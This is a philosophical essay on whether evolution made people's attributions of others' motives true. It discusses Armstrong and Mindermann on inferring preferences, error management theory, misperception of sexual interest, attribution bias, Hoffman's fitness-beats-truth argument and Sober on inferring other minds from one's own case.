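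This is how Fodor would distinguish true attributions from useful ones. But it doesn't show that selection made people's attributions true, because a reader gains nothing by matching the structure of someone's brain unless the match improves his predictions. It sometimes does, because drink, fatigue and fear change how well a person pursues her aims more than they change the aims. A reader who treats wants and self-control as separate can guess what the reluctant smoker will do when she is tired, but one who has only memorized her habits has to see her tired first. Brain structure therefore helps the reliability argument where it produces differences in behavior that a cruder reading would miss.

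Stuart Armstrong denies that preferences are part of this structure at all. In Armstrong (2019), *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he replies to a commenter, Veedrac, who accepted that simplicity cannot distinguish a pair from its negation but argued that it might still distinguish two physical people. One competently pursues a good outcome, and the other is "nega-competent" and reliably pursues an outcome that is bad by her own standards. One would expect them to have different machinery, even if we can describe their behavior in the same two ways.

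Armstrong answers that the claim "agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which we adopt to predict someone, from a "preference stance", which we adopt to find out what she wants so that we can satisfy it. A stance that is good for one purpose can be bad for the other. He thinks people confuse the two stances because evolution gave us what he calls an empathy machine, which models others as human and gives us both a prediction of their behavior and a motive for it. Because everyone's machine is much the same, its results seem to be facts about the person we are judging. He adds that a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly, conclude that they are fully rational, and "not be wrong".

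Armstrong's reply works against anyone who expects to find wants labeled as such in the brain. An engineer can program a thermostat to minimize a penalty or to maximize a reward equal to that penalty with its sign changed, and the circuit may be the same. Someone who opened the thermostat and found a number that falls as the room warms couldn't tell from the number alone whether it represented discomfort or a perverse sort of pleasure.

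But Armstrong may concede too much. When we say that someone wants something, we partly mean that she tends to bring it about. If so, the claim that a woman wants illness and reliably works against everything she wants just uses "want" for what other people call aversion, as the engineer uses a minus sign. It isn't a rival hypothesis about her. This answers the wholesale reversal for both Veedrac and Ada without relying on selection, because it follows from how we use the word.

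Armstrong could rightly call this a normative assumption, since it ties wants to a minimum of competence. It is a weak one, because it rules out a person who is wrong about everything but allows people to be wrong about many particular things. The reluctant smoker tends to get what she wants in most of her life, so we can't tell from the assumption whether her smoking is an exception.

### Whether simple attributions are true

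All these replies depend on finding a difference in what readers can predict. Attributions can also differ in how much energy and time a reader's brain uses to make them. If two attributions predict equally well, selection can favor the one that uses less energy or time. This supports the reliability argument only if that attribution is also the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann examine a version of this idea for machines. They ask whether the simplest planner-reward pair that fits a person's behavior is also the sensible one, measuring a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

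Suppose we have a program for the shortest pair $(p, R)$. Adding a line that applies $p$ to $R$ gives the whole policy $\pi$. We can then turn $\pi$ into any of the degenerate pairs with another short line, such as "do $\pi$, whatever the reward" for the indifferent planner. So each degenerate pair is at most a few lines longer than the shortest pair. The same is true of the negated pair, which needs only an added instruction to reverse the signs. This holds in any reasonable programming language, which excludes languages built to give the preferred answer a short name. An appendix extends the argument to measures that also count computing time.

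Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer, mainly because a sensible account has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of human rationality would have to give the size of this effect for each product and perhaps each person. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and arguments sometimes change their minds, so their behavior alone doesn't seem to determine which actions are mistakes. Finally, philosophers and economists have searched for a simple rule for dividing behavior into wants and errors and haven't found one.

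Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected that none of this shows the sensible pair to be longer than its rivals. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, and the shortest way to describe the policy might be to describe a human planner and a human reward function and apply the planner to the reward function. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, and the complexity of human biases would lengthen every accurate account, including the degenerate ones.

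He also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one can always construct a silly alternative, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens whatever the initial conditions. If a few extra lines were enough to defeat simplicity, then simplicity would also fail in physics, where most people think it works.

Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens and what would happen in other circumstances. His problem is how to divide a person's behavior into wants and mistakes once we already know all that about her. He also argued that, unlike the degenerate pairs, the sensible pair produces a detailed map of how far each act falls short of what would be best for the person. This shortfall is always zero for the indifferent and greedy planners, and always one for the anti-greedy planner. He compared the pairs to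 compressed files. A file that unpacks into two complicated pictures should be bigger than one that unpacks into the first picture and a blank page.

Kokotajlo thought this begged the question, because if the shortest way to produce the behavior goes through human wants and biases, it already includes an account of people's mistakes. Armstrong agreed that this was possible but said someone would have to show it, and that the long failure to find a simple rule was evidence against it.

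Kokotajlo is right about the logic. The proved part of the result is only that the degenerate pairs come close to the shortest, so the sensible pair could still be the shortest of all. He didn't claim that it is, and suspected that simplicity wasn't enough. His point about physics is less convincing for the negated pair. He thought that a search for the simplest theory wouldn't settle on one with a needless twist, because the twisted version is the original with something added. That is true of a theory with a double negation. But "take the lowest total" is no longer than "take the highest", and a harm of 3 is as easy to write as a benefit of 3, so neither smoker in the last two rows of the table is a twisted version of the other.

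Armstrong and Mindermann's machine is given the whole policy at the start, but a human reader has seen the woman on only a few mornings. To use the greedy reading, he would need an entry for every situation she might face, including those he has never seen. This soon becomes hopeless, as it did for the naive players in Robalino and Robson's model. A small brain that has to generalize from little evidence will do better with a few wants and a few common weaknesses. Selection should therefore tend to remove the degenerate readings that the proof cannot remove, because they demand more of the brain. The attribution that demands least of a brain isn't the one with the shortest program, though. As Armstrong points out, an account in terms of human feelings is simple for us because we already have the machinery, but would be complex for an agent that had to build it.

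Kokotajlo suggests that simplicity may sometimes be enough to choose between accounts of what a person values. His example is someone who says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives where others can see, and gives to charities that do no good. We could suppose that he does care and add an excuse for each lapse, or suppose that he wants his friends to think he is kind. Both accounts can fit his behavior equally well, but the second is shorter because it needs no excuses, and many people would accept it for that reason.

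Simplicity can't decide between two accounts of the reluctant smoker's values, because both use the same three numbers: the pleasure of 1, the harm of 3, and the weight of a fifth that she gives to the future. Her neighbor can treat the fifth as part of what she wants, so that she really does care much more about today than about tomorrow. On this view, she restricts her own choices in the evening because what she wants then conflicts with what she wants in the morning. Or he can treat the fifth as an error, so that she cares about her whole life but fails to act on it. Either way, he makes the same forecasts and earns the same 0.3 for locking up her tobacco. If she asks for it back in the morning, he can use the numbers to predict that she will be angry if he refuses, but not to determine whether refusing would be kind.

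## When does a false attribution pay as well as a true one?

Selection can't choose between attributions that predict the same behavior. But a false attribution can also do as well as a true one when it predicts worse. Suppose a man from a small band meets strangers at a river. If he approaches a hostile stranger he loses 100. If he keeps away from a peaceful one he loses 5, because they might have traded. He should keep away whenever the chance of hostility, $p$, is high enough that

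$$100\,p > 5\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{5}{105} \approx 0.048.$$

Suppose one stranger in ten is hostile and nothing in strangers' manner shows which ones are. Over 100 meetings, a man who trusts everyone loses 1,000. A man who believes every stranger is hostile avoids them all and loses 450. He is wrong about 90 people's motives, but he loses no more than a man who knows that only one in ten is hostile, because that man also avoids them all.

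### Error management

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, argue that unequal harm from different mistakes shaped the mind. If one kind of mistake regularly harmed our ancestors more than the opposite kind, selection favored people who leaned toward the less harmful one, even if they made more mistakes overall. Engineers set smoke alarms on the same principle, accepting some false alarms from burnt toast because a missed fire is much worse.

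Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, turn the idea into a rule for how much evidence someone should require. Let $s$ be the state in question, such as a stranger's hostility, and $e$ the evidence. With each mistake measured by what it loses compared with judging correctly, a person should adopt the belief when

$$\frac{P(e \mid s)}{P(e \mid \text{not } s)} > \frac{P(\text{not } s)}{P(s)} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

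The left side is how many times likelier the evidence is if the stranger is hostile than if he is peaceful. For the man at the river, the right side is 9 × 5/100 = 0.45, so he should keep away even from someone whose manner is twice as common among peaceful strangers as among hostile ones. Haselton and Nettle give the example of an animal that has to tell snakes from sticks. If there are nine sticks to every snake and a missed snake is 50 times worse than a needless jump, the animal should jump even at a shape that sticks produce five times as often as snakes do.

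If a false alarm is the more harmful mistake, the bias reverses. Haselton and Nettle imagine a woman judging whether a man will stay with her, when 60 percent of men would. If being deserted is six times as harmful as missing a committed man, she should doubt him until she has evidence about four times as likely to come from a man who would stay as from one who would leave.

In one experiment, mostly white participants watched either a frightening film or another clip and then judged neutral faces. Those who had watched the frightening film saw more anger in men's faces, especially those of Black and Arab men. In other experiments, darkness strengthened ethnic stereotypes about violence but had little effect on stereotypes about laziness or ignorance. A general dislike of outsiders should have strengthened both kinds of stereotype, so this pattern fits a bias that grows when missing a threat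 would be more dangerous.

### Accurate belief with cautious action

The man who knew the true chance of hostility believed nothing false and did as well as the suspicious man. McKay and Efferson (2010) center their criticism on this point in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, both men at the river believe every stranger is hostile, even though one of them thinks nine in ten are peaceful.

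McKay and Efferson illustrate the point with a man in a bar. Suppose 2 percent of women would welcome his approach, and approaching is worthwhile if the chance of a welcome is above 1 percent. He approaches every woman he meets, and 98 percent turn him down. An onlooker might think he greatly overestimates his appeal, but he may know the odds exactly.

They also work out how strong a belief has to be before it justifies caution. For someone who always picks the better option, the required probability is $1/(1+z)$, where the worse mistake is $z$ times as bad as the other. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the man at the river should keep away only if hostility is more likely than not. If a miss is twice as bad, one chance in three is enough, and if it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is the 4.8 percent above. Doubling the asymmetry from there lowers the threshold only to 2.4 percent. Most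 of the effect comes from small asymmetries, so people with perfectly accurate beliefs can act very cautiously even when the stakes are not extreme.

A man may also keep away for reasons other than believing that hostility is likely. He may overestimate the harm a hostile stranger could do, or wrongly think that a mistake in this kind of meeting could be deadly. An overestimate of one factor can also make up for an underestimate of another. So an observer can't infer a man's belief from his caution, just as she couldn't infer the smoker's values from her purchases.

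Accurate beliefs have a clear advantage when there are signs to base them on. Suppose half the strangers carry spears. Of these, 18 percent are hostile, compared with 2 percent of the unarmed ones, so the overall chance that a stranger is hostile is still one in ten.

| Reader | Loss over 100 meetings, no signs | Loss over 100 meetings, half carry spears |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
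| Believes everyone hostile | 450 | 450 |
| Knows the chances | 450 | 305 |

The well-informed man avoids the armed strangers, losing 41 trades worth 5 each, and approaches the unarmed ones, one of whom attacks him. His losses total 205 + 100 = 305. The information helps him because avoiding a group is better only when the chance of attack is above 4.8 percent, and the chance is above that for armed strangers and below it for unarmed ones. If 6 percent of unarmed strangers were hostile, he would avoid them too and do no better than the man who suspects everybody. A false attribution does as well as an accurate one only where better information would never change what the person judging does.

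### When selection would bias the belief

A false belief also affects more decisions than a cautious habit does. A man who believes that strangers are hostile may attack them as well as avoid them. Suppose that each attack on a peaceful stranger starts a feud in which he loses 40. If he attacks all 100 strangers, he loses 3,600 from feuds with the 90 peaceful ones, even if every attack on a hostile one succeeds. A man who knows that only one stranger in ten is hostile keeps away without attacking, because that risk justifies avoidance but not a feud. Selection could therefore favor accurate beliefs, with caution built separately into each kind of decision.

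McKay and Efferson point out that error management predicts false beliefs only if something limits people's ability to hold the beliefs the evidence supports. Such a limit could reverse the conclusion above. For example, when a stranger reaches for a stone, a person's brain might be unable to combine a small probability of attack with a large loss quickly enough. If only a strong conviction that the stranger means harm can make the person move in time, selection can make people move sooner only by strengthening that conviction. Whether human brains have this limit is an empirical question that cautious behavior alone can't settle.

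Dennett's intentional stance assumes that people mostly believe what is true, but in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), he and Ryan McKay ask whether any false beliefs are products of design rather than breakdowns or tolerable side effects. To qualify, a belief must have been useful regularly and not by luck. It must be a real belief, not a cautious policy followed by someone who suspends judgment. The benefit must also come from the false belief itself, which rules out false alarms that are only a side effect of a usefully sensitive alarm system. They conclude that only positive illusions qualify, meaning people's inflated views of their own qualities, prospects and control over events.

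Positive illusions are mainly about oneself. If McKay and Dennett are right, suspicion of strangers is either a policy of caution or a side effect, and selection has not favored false beliefs about other people's motives for their own sake. People would still have many such beliefs, because a mind quick to detect threats produces them whether or not they are useful in themselves.

Researchers disagree about whether a cautious policy can replace a false belief. In *Evolving beliefs*, their reply to commentators, McKay and Dennett report that Haselton and Buss, and a commentator, Johnson, think a misbelief may produce useful behavior more effectively than a cautious policy. McKay and Dennett allow that a misbelief can be beneficial if it boosts confidence that others can see is sincere. A man who expects an attack might also look more alert than one who is only guarding against the possibility,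 and so deter it. Selection could then favor biased beliefs over cautious policies, but this explanation requires evidence that people respond to the man's conviction and not just to his raised spear.

### Men's judgments of women's sexual interest

Haselton and Buss applied their theory to courtship. An ancestral man lost more by missing a woman's real interest, and with it a chance to have a child, than by imagining interest and wasting some time, so they predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest. Because desertion could leave a woman raising a child alone, they also predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment.

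In their first study, 217 students rated on a seven-point scale how much sexual interest various behaviors show, such as smiling at someone at a party. On average, men gave higher ratings than women did, both to women's behavior and to men's. Across both, men's ratings averaged 3.70 and women's 3.39. So the study couldn't show that men misjudge women in particular.

In the second study, 289 students used a scale from −3 (extremely unlikely) to +3 (extremely likely). On average, men rated the sexual interest behind women's behavior at 0.12, while women rated other women at −0.34 and themselves at −1.69. Haselton and Buss suspected that women understate their own interest to protect their reputations and overstate that of other women, who are rivals. Women's actual interest would then fall between women's two ratings, both of which were lower than the men's.

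The size of the error depends heavily on which comparison is more accurate. From the reported means and spreads, the gap is about 0.4 standard deviations when measured against women's ratings of other women, which would be a modest error, and about 1.5 against women's ratings of themselves, which would be a very large one. On a separate questionnaire, women rated men's commitment at 1.21 and men rated their own at 1.65. The theory predicted this difference, but men may have overstated their own commitment.

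In *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?* (2014), Carin Perilloux and Robert Kurzban found the usual gap between men's estimates of women's interest and women's own reports, but proposed that women understate their intentions and men judge them accurately. Men kept to their ratings even when given an incentive, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study that varied the order of the questions. With one order, women reported more interest and the gap shrank to 8 percent. The researchers' best guess was that women's under-reporting accounts for about half of the usual gap and men's overestimation for the rest.

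The dispute also led to a preregistered test, in which researchers commit to their predictions and analysis before collecting data. Murray, von Hippel, Trivers, Haselton and a colleague published it in 2017 (cited in Chicago Policy Review's *Sexual Adaptation and Miscommunication in the Age of #MeToo*). According to its title, the results suggest that men do overestimate women's intent. Two of the researchers had a stake in theories that the result supports, but preregistration leaves less room for that to influence the analysis.

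Speed-dating studies use real encounters instead of imaginary scenarios. In a study of 199 people, *The Misperception of Sexual Interest* (Perilloux, Easton and Buss, 2012), women underestimated men's interest, and the men most likely to overestimate women's interest were those who favored short-term relationships or rated themselves attractive. *Sex Differences in Misperceptions of Sexual Interest* (2020) reports a study of 586 men and 640 women, who rated their own interest in each partner and the interest they thought the partner had in return. Men again guessed too high and women too low, but the difference between the sexes became negligible once the researchers controlled for each person's own interest and openness to casual sex. According to Ellwood (2020), in *Study offers new psychological explanation*, these two factors explained the difference completely.

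The proposed explanation is projection, in which people assume that others feel much as they do. Men tended to be more interested than women, so men who projected their interest overestimated women's, and women who projected theirs underestimated men's. Other work is consistent with this explanation. In *Misperception of Romantic and Sexual Interests*, a dissertation that compared projection with error management, people's own interest strongly predicted their mistakes, while their value as a mate did not significantly predict them. Hedrih (2026), in *Men who think they are attractive*, describes a study in which men perceived more sexual intent in women's behavior when the men themselves were more aroused.

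Haselton and Buss had considered projection and rejected it, because men didn't attribute their own level of interest to everyone. Men rated their own interest at 0.54, other men's at 1.29 and women's at 0.12. These averages count against the idea that men copy their own feelings onto others, but not against partial projection, in which men who are more interested than average also give higher-than-average estimates of others' interest.

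Projection may explain a result that Haselton and Buss took as support for their theory. They predicted that men would not overestimate their sisters' interest in other men, since a brother gains nothing from that mistake. Men did rate their sisters' interest much lower than other women's (−1.03 against 0.02 on the same questions), but a man also has no sexual interest in his sister to project. Women rated their brothers' interest far lower than other men's (−0.50 against 1.37), and lower than men rated their own or other men's. Haselton and Buss had not predicted that, and they conceded that people may avoid thinking about siblings sexually.

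Projection and error management could both be true, since projection is a mental process and error management is a reason why selection might have kept it. If men who overestimated women's interest left more offspring, selection could have produced the bias by making interested men project. The evidence so far doesn't require this, because people who projected for any reason would make the same mistakes. A good test would change the consequences of overestimating and underestimating a woman's interest while holding the man's own interest fixed. Haselton and Buss suggest a similar test. They expect the bias to disappear when men judge women past childbearing age, though men's own interest might be lower in that case too.

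Even people with a consistent bias may be good at telling one person or signal from another. Haselton and Nettle report that men and women agreed almost perfectly about which dating behaviors show more interest, with correlations above 0.9, but disagreed about how much interest any of them shows. In two preregistered studies of established couples, Dobson, Campbell and Stanton (2018) found that people were good at recognizing the particular ways their partners made sexual advances. But contrary to the usual finding, women overestimated their partners' advances, and men underestimated them or showed no bias. Error management could allow for the men's result, since a man who misses an advance from a long-term partner will get others, but it is harder to see why it would predict the women's.

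The man's mistake does him little harm but may do a good deal of harm to the woman he pursues. The theory considers only how a mistake affects the reproduction of the person who makes it, so it predicts bias most readily where the mistake hurts somebody else. *Men and women tend to read sexual assault victims' emotions differently* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes a recent study in which men underestimated how upset women would be after a sexual assault by a partner. The study doesn't establish that selection produced this error, but a man can make it without suffering the distress he underestimates.

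### Explaining what people do by their character

People often explain a person's act by her character or attitudes, even when they know circumstances pushed her into it. For example, someone reads a student's essay defending an unpopular government, learns that a teacher assigned that position, and still concludes that the student favors the government. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error.

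Andrews (2001), in *The psychology of social chess and the evolution of attribution mechanisms*, reviews earlier experiments in light of three evolutionary explanations and reports no new experiment. One explanation is that people consider a mismatch between act and mind only when it could affect them. A listener with no stake in the student's real politics may take the essay at face value, and the mistake does him no harm. He should still be alert to deception, because missing it could hurt him. If this explanation is right, people make the error because it saves effort.

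Another explanation is error management. A man who steals because his friends egged him on may be honest at other times. Someone who wrongly treats him as a thief loses a decent partner, but someone who wrongly excuses him may be robbed. Haselton and Nettle think the second mistake is often worse, which favors suspicion, and predict that people will be most prone to wrongly seeing dangerous traits, such as aggressiveness and deceit, in others.

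They support this with a 1983 study by Reeder and Spores. When a character stole from a charitable fund, people judged him immoral whether or not his date had encouraged him to steal. When he gave money to the fund, they gave him less credit if she had encouraged the gift. Discounting good behavior under pressure but not bad behavior is what someone guarding against bad partners should do. A general failure to notice circumstances does not easily explain this asymmetry, since the same people noticed them when the act was generous.

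Andrews also considers whether such judgments improve the judge's reputation. A woman who condemns the thief's character may persuade her neighbors that she would never steal. This would change the step of the debunking argument on which an attribution affects the judge's success only through how she responds to the person she is judging. If bystanders reward one description over another, selection can favor one of two attributions that predict the same acts. But it would favor whichever sounded better to the neighbors, which need not be the true one.

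Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) note that most researchers call this tendency an error, but they argue for reconsidering whether the word "bias" applies. It may be less of an error than psychologists have supposed, because an act under pressure can still be evidence of a person's views. Suppose half the students in a group support a government, and that 80 percent of its supporters but only 50 percent of its opponents would write a convincing essay in its defense when told to. A convincing essay then raises the chance that its writer is a supporter from 50 percent to 0.8/1.3, or about 62 percent. A reader is right to raise their estimate that far, but would be wrong to raise it to 90 percent, so how much people change their judgments matters more than the fact that they change them.

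*Hedging Bets*, a book chapter on international conflict, extends the defense of this tendency to cover governments. Before 1914, European states treated their rivals' armaments as signs of hostile intent. Inferring intent from an arms buildup can help a state detect threats and prepare for war, but it can also make war more likely if each side takes the other's precautions as proof of aggression. In the river example, the man's suspicion didn't change how many strangers were hostile. But if strangers notice his suspicion and become hostile in return, his false belief may come true, much as a woman may try to quit smoking because her family keeps telling her she wants to.

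### Fitness beats truth

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues try to prove that selection works against true perception in general. They compare two strategies for choosing among options whose real state is hidden. The "truth" strategy estimates the most probable state behind each option and picks the option whose estimated state has the best payoff. The "fitness" strategy averages the payoff over every state that might lie behind each option and picks the option with the highest average.

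Suppose the man at the river has to approach one of two strangers. Based on his appearance, the first has a 60 percent chance of being a trader, worth 5, and a 40 percent chance of being a raider, worth −100. The second has a 95 percent chance of being a harmless traveler, worth 1, and a 5 percent chance of being a trader. A man using the truth strategy takes the first stranger to be a trader and the second to be a traveler, and approaches the first because 5 is more than 1. A man using the fitness strategy compares the average values, −37 and 1.2, and approaches the second.

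Under the theorem, if a creature can have $n$ different perceptions, the chance that the fitness strategy strictly beats truth is at least $(n-3)/(n-1)$ across all possible payoffs and starting probabilities. That minimum is 80 percent with 11 perceptions and 98 percent with 101. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman draws the sweeping conclusion that perceptions, including those of space, time and physical objects, are "a species-specific guide to behavior".

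The man who uses the truth strategy, however, knows that there is a 40 percent chance of a raider but acts as if there were none. Someone who weighed all the probabilities by the payoffs would choose exactly as the fitness strategy does. So the theorem doesn't show that the fitness strategy has an advantage over a person with accurate beliefs about how likely each motive is. It shows that acting on a single best guess is usually worse than acting on all the possibilities, as McKay and Efferson's well-informed man does.

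Under the fitness strategy, selection might give a man only the final figures, −37 and 1.2, and no beliefs about raiders. But these figures hold only if he is alone at the river. If he travels with ten armed companions, he might lose only 2 to a raider, which makes the first stranger worth 2.2 on average and the better choice. He can work this out if he knows how likely each motive is, but not from the stored figures alone. The philosopher Manolo Martínez makes a related objection in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019). He argues that Hoffman's results apply to creatures that respond to a single cue, and that a creature that has to combine several kinds of information to find out what is useful does best by first forming a picture of how things are.

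The answer also depends on which payoffs we count. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, another paper in Hoffman's program, examines whether payoffs preserve structures in the world, such as the order of quantities from small to large. If five quantities have payoffs in random order, the chance that the payoffs rise in step with the quantities is only 1 in 120. The paper covers just four kinds of structure and leaves others for further study. But real payoffs aren't drawn at random. Ada's payoff from going to Ben's favorite camp depends on what Ben prefers, so an accurate ranking of his preferences is also useful to her.

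Whether the theorem applies to attributions of motive therefore depends on how people use them. In Robalino and Robson's model, a stored reaction to each kind of game would fail because new games keep arriving. If a judgment serves a single decision with steady payoffs, such as whether to flee from an armed stranger, a stored reaction may be enough, even if the belief behind it is wrong or missing. Hoffman could reply that preferences are part of the human guide to behavior, much as Tooby and Cosmides compared beliefs and desires to colors. That reply rests on his general view of perception, and the theorem doesn't establish that view for preferences.

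In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Stich argued for a more limited conclusion, that selection doesn't guarantee true beliefs. Selection can act only on the variants that happen to arise, and chance can spread an inferior one. A very cautious way of thinking can also be best for survival and still produce more false beliefs than a less cautious one. For example, someone who gives up a food after one bout of sickness will often be wrong that it was poisonous. Haselton and Nettle describe experiments in which one such bout was enough to create a lasting aversion.

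The man at the river could answer Stich's second point with the earlier reply, because a person can avoid a food without believing it is poisonous. That reply does not answer Stich's first point, which applies even where truth would have been useful. The first point weakens Carruthers's claim that innate beliefs would have no reason to exist unless they were true, because some features of the mind may have no reason to exist.

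A blog post by the Evangelical Philosophical Society (2008) goes further than Stich, claiming that a man might survive by taking a lion for a shrub, as long as the belief makes him run. But he would need an unusual desire to run from shrubs, and the combination would fail when he wanted shade or firewood. Such false beliefs help only if other false or strange attitudes cancel out their effects in every situation. The post also objects that a theory on which evolution makes all our beliefs unreliable would undermine itself, since scientists study evolution with evolved minds. This objection does not apply to a claim limited to attributions of motive, because researchers can compare such attributions with other evidence, as the speed-dating studies did.

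### Which attributions are at risk

The argument that false beliefs can be useful casts the most doubt on judgments about danger. A missed threat can be fatal, the evidence is often poor, and hostile people have reason to hide their intentions. Experience may not correct a false suspicion. A man who avoids every stranger never finds out how many of them were peaceful, so he can overestimate the danger all his life and believe that caution has kept him alive.

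Judgments of blame have some of the same weaknesses. Someone who drops a friend for being dishonest won't see her behave honestly later, and his other friends may admire him for dropping her. In courtship, people do learn from being turned down, and the evidence that men evolved to overestimate women's interest is weaker than Haselton and Buss first thought. But whether the cause is that missed chances reduced ancestral men's reproduction more than rejections did, or that men project their own feelings, a man's confidence that a woman is interested may reflect his own interest as much as hers.

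The argument casts much less doubt on judgments about goals that people pursue in plain view. Mistaking a reach for the salt at dinner for a reach for the bread, or the reverse, does little harm and lasts about a second. The argument also doesn't undermine most judgments about what friends and trading partners prefer. Ada loses if she thinks Ben prefers fish when he prefers roots, and she may lose as much from the opposite mistake. Haselton and Nettle make a similar point about hostility within a group, where suspecting an innocent companion can start a harmful quarrel. People may also compare motives correctly even when they misjudge their overall strength. A man who sees too much hostility everywhere may still be right that a raised spear shows more of it than a nod.

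Whether someone has reason to favor one reading of the smoker over another depends on what he has to decide. The shopkeeper sells her cigarettes whether she is contented or reluctant, so misjudging her does him no harm, and he has no incentive to favor either reading or to get it right. A neighbor deciding whether to lend her money has more at stake. If he wrongly takes her smoking as a sign that she doesn't keep her resolutions, he loses a little interest and perhaps her friendship, but if he wrongly trusts her, he loses the money. He therefore has reason to act on the harsher reading, and may come to believe it, even if she has never failed to repay anyone.

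## What follows from reader and target sharing an evolved mind?

The same evolutionary history produced the mind of a reader and the mind of his target, the person he is trying to read, and they have nearly the same kind of brain. The reader directly experiences only his own mind, but he could infer other people's motives from his own. He may therefore not need selection to have given him true beliefs about them.

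### Reasoning from one's own case

John Stuart Mill argued this way in 1865, concluding that other people have feelings because they have bodies like his and show the outward signs that feelings cause in him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* lists the standard objections, which are that Mill generalizes from a single case and that nobody could check his conclusion even in principle, since nobody can have another person's experiences. It also separates a "thick" doubt about whether other people have minds at all from a "thin" doubt about what a particular person thinks or feels. Only the thin doubt matters here, because everyone who argues about the smoker agrees that she has a mind.

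In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober agrees that one's own case proves nothing by itself. He usually drinks water because he is thirsty, and it seems sensible to suppose that other people do too. He walks down State Street at lunchtime because he craves spicy food, but it would be silly to suppose that everyone else on the street craves it. He has observed himself equally well in both cases, so something else he knows must make the first inference more reasonable than the second.

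Sober compares two minds to two urns of colored balls. Drawing a thousand balls from one urn gives no information about the other if their contents are unrelated, but drawing a single ball may give a good deal if they are related. So whether one mind is evidence about another depends on how strongly minds are correlated, not on sample size, as the usual objection assumes. A skeptic who says that nothing follows from his own case is assuming that minds aren't correlated at all.

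### The common ancestor

Suppose Self and Other both show some behavior, and Self does so because of a mental state M. Another inner mechanism, A, could produce the same behavior. Sober asks whether finding M in Self is evidence that Other has M rather than A.

He borrows the rule biologists use to reconstruct family trees, which is to prefer the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Sparrows and robins have wings and crocodiles don't. If their common ancestor had no wings, a tree that puts the two birds together needs wings to evolve only once, while a tree that puts robins with crocodiles needs at least two changes. The same reasoning applies to minds. If Self and Other share a behavior that their common ancestor lacked, one change is enough to explain it when both have M, but two are needed when Self has M and Other has A.

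The primatologist Frans de Waal used this argument to defend attributing human-like states to apes. It conflicts with a rule from C. Lloyd Morgan, a founder of animal psychology, that an animal's behavior should be explained by the lowest mental faculty that would produce it. Sober points out that the rule guards against crediting animals with too much but makes it easier to credit them with too little.

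Sober doesn't think simplicity is valuable for its own sake. He trusts it here because it agrees with an inequality about probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{Self has } M \mid \text{Other has } M) > \Pr(\text{Self has } M \mid \text{Other has } A).$$

This means that a person is more likely to have M if the other person has it too. The inequality follows from three assumptions, and Sober credits the essentials of the proof to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

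- **Heritability.** A descendant is more likely to have M if its ancestor had M than if its ancestor had A. M may still be more likely to disappear than to survive.
- **Chance.** All the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Screening-off.** Once two lineages separate, they evolve independently.

A simple case shows how the proof works. Let the common ancestor have M with probability $a$, and otherwise A. A descendant has M with probability $h$ if the ancestor had M, and with probability $l$ if the ancestor had A. The chance that both descendants have M exceeds what it would be if they were unrelated by

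$$\big[a h^2+(1-a)l^2\big]-\big[a h+(1-a)l\big]^2=a(1-a)(h-l)^2.$$

This is positive whenever $h$ is greater than $l$ and $a$ is neither 0 nor 1, so if one has M, the other is more likely to have it.

The formula also shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose M and A were equally likely in the ancestor, and each descendant keeps the ancestor's mechanism with the probability in the first column.

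| Chance of keeping the ancestor's mechanism | Chance Self has M if Other has M | Chance Self has M if Other has A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.6 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1.02 |

The second column also gives the chance that Other has M once Self has found M in himself, which was 50 percent before he looked. At 0.70, each descendant resembles the ancestor more often than not, but finding M in himself raises the chance that Other has it only to 58 percent. The gain depends on the square of $h - l$ because the trait has to be inherited unchanged along both branches. Thirst belongs near the top of the table. A taste for spicy food and the exact weight someone gives to her health twenty years from now belong near the bottom. Sober gives no such figures and leaves open how strong the support is in any particular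 case.

Sober does explain why the correlation should be weaker for distant relatives. Suppose X and Y share a recent ancestor, and Z branched off earlier. Sober multiplies the correlations along the path between any two of them. If X and Y each have a correlation of 0.9 with their shared ancestor, their correlation with each other is 0.81. If that ancestor has a correlation of 0.8 with the older ancestor it shares with Z, and Z has a correlation of 0.72 with that older ancestor, the correlation between X and Z is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.72, or about 0.52. X could still correlate more strongly with Z than with Y if traits changed much faster on some branches than on others.

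The common cause doesn't have to be genetic. Children tend to speak Korean if their parents do, pupils of the same teacher resemble each other, and someone with the flu has reason to suspect that his neighbors have it too. So if two people grew up on the same cooking and one likes spicy food, she may have good reason to think the other does too.

### When the inference fails

Sober describes several conditions under which the inference loses its support. It fails if the behavior evolved separately in the two lineages. Some ants capture and exploit other ants, but ants and human slave-owners didn't inherit the practice from a common ancestor, so the human motives aren't evidence about the ants'. The inference also loses its support if the behavior runs on different neural machinery in the two individuals. Two changes must then have occurred whether or not the individuals share the mental state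 M, so attributing M to both doesn't reduce the number of changes. The inference also requires common ancestors, and Sober doubts that it works for computers.

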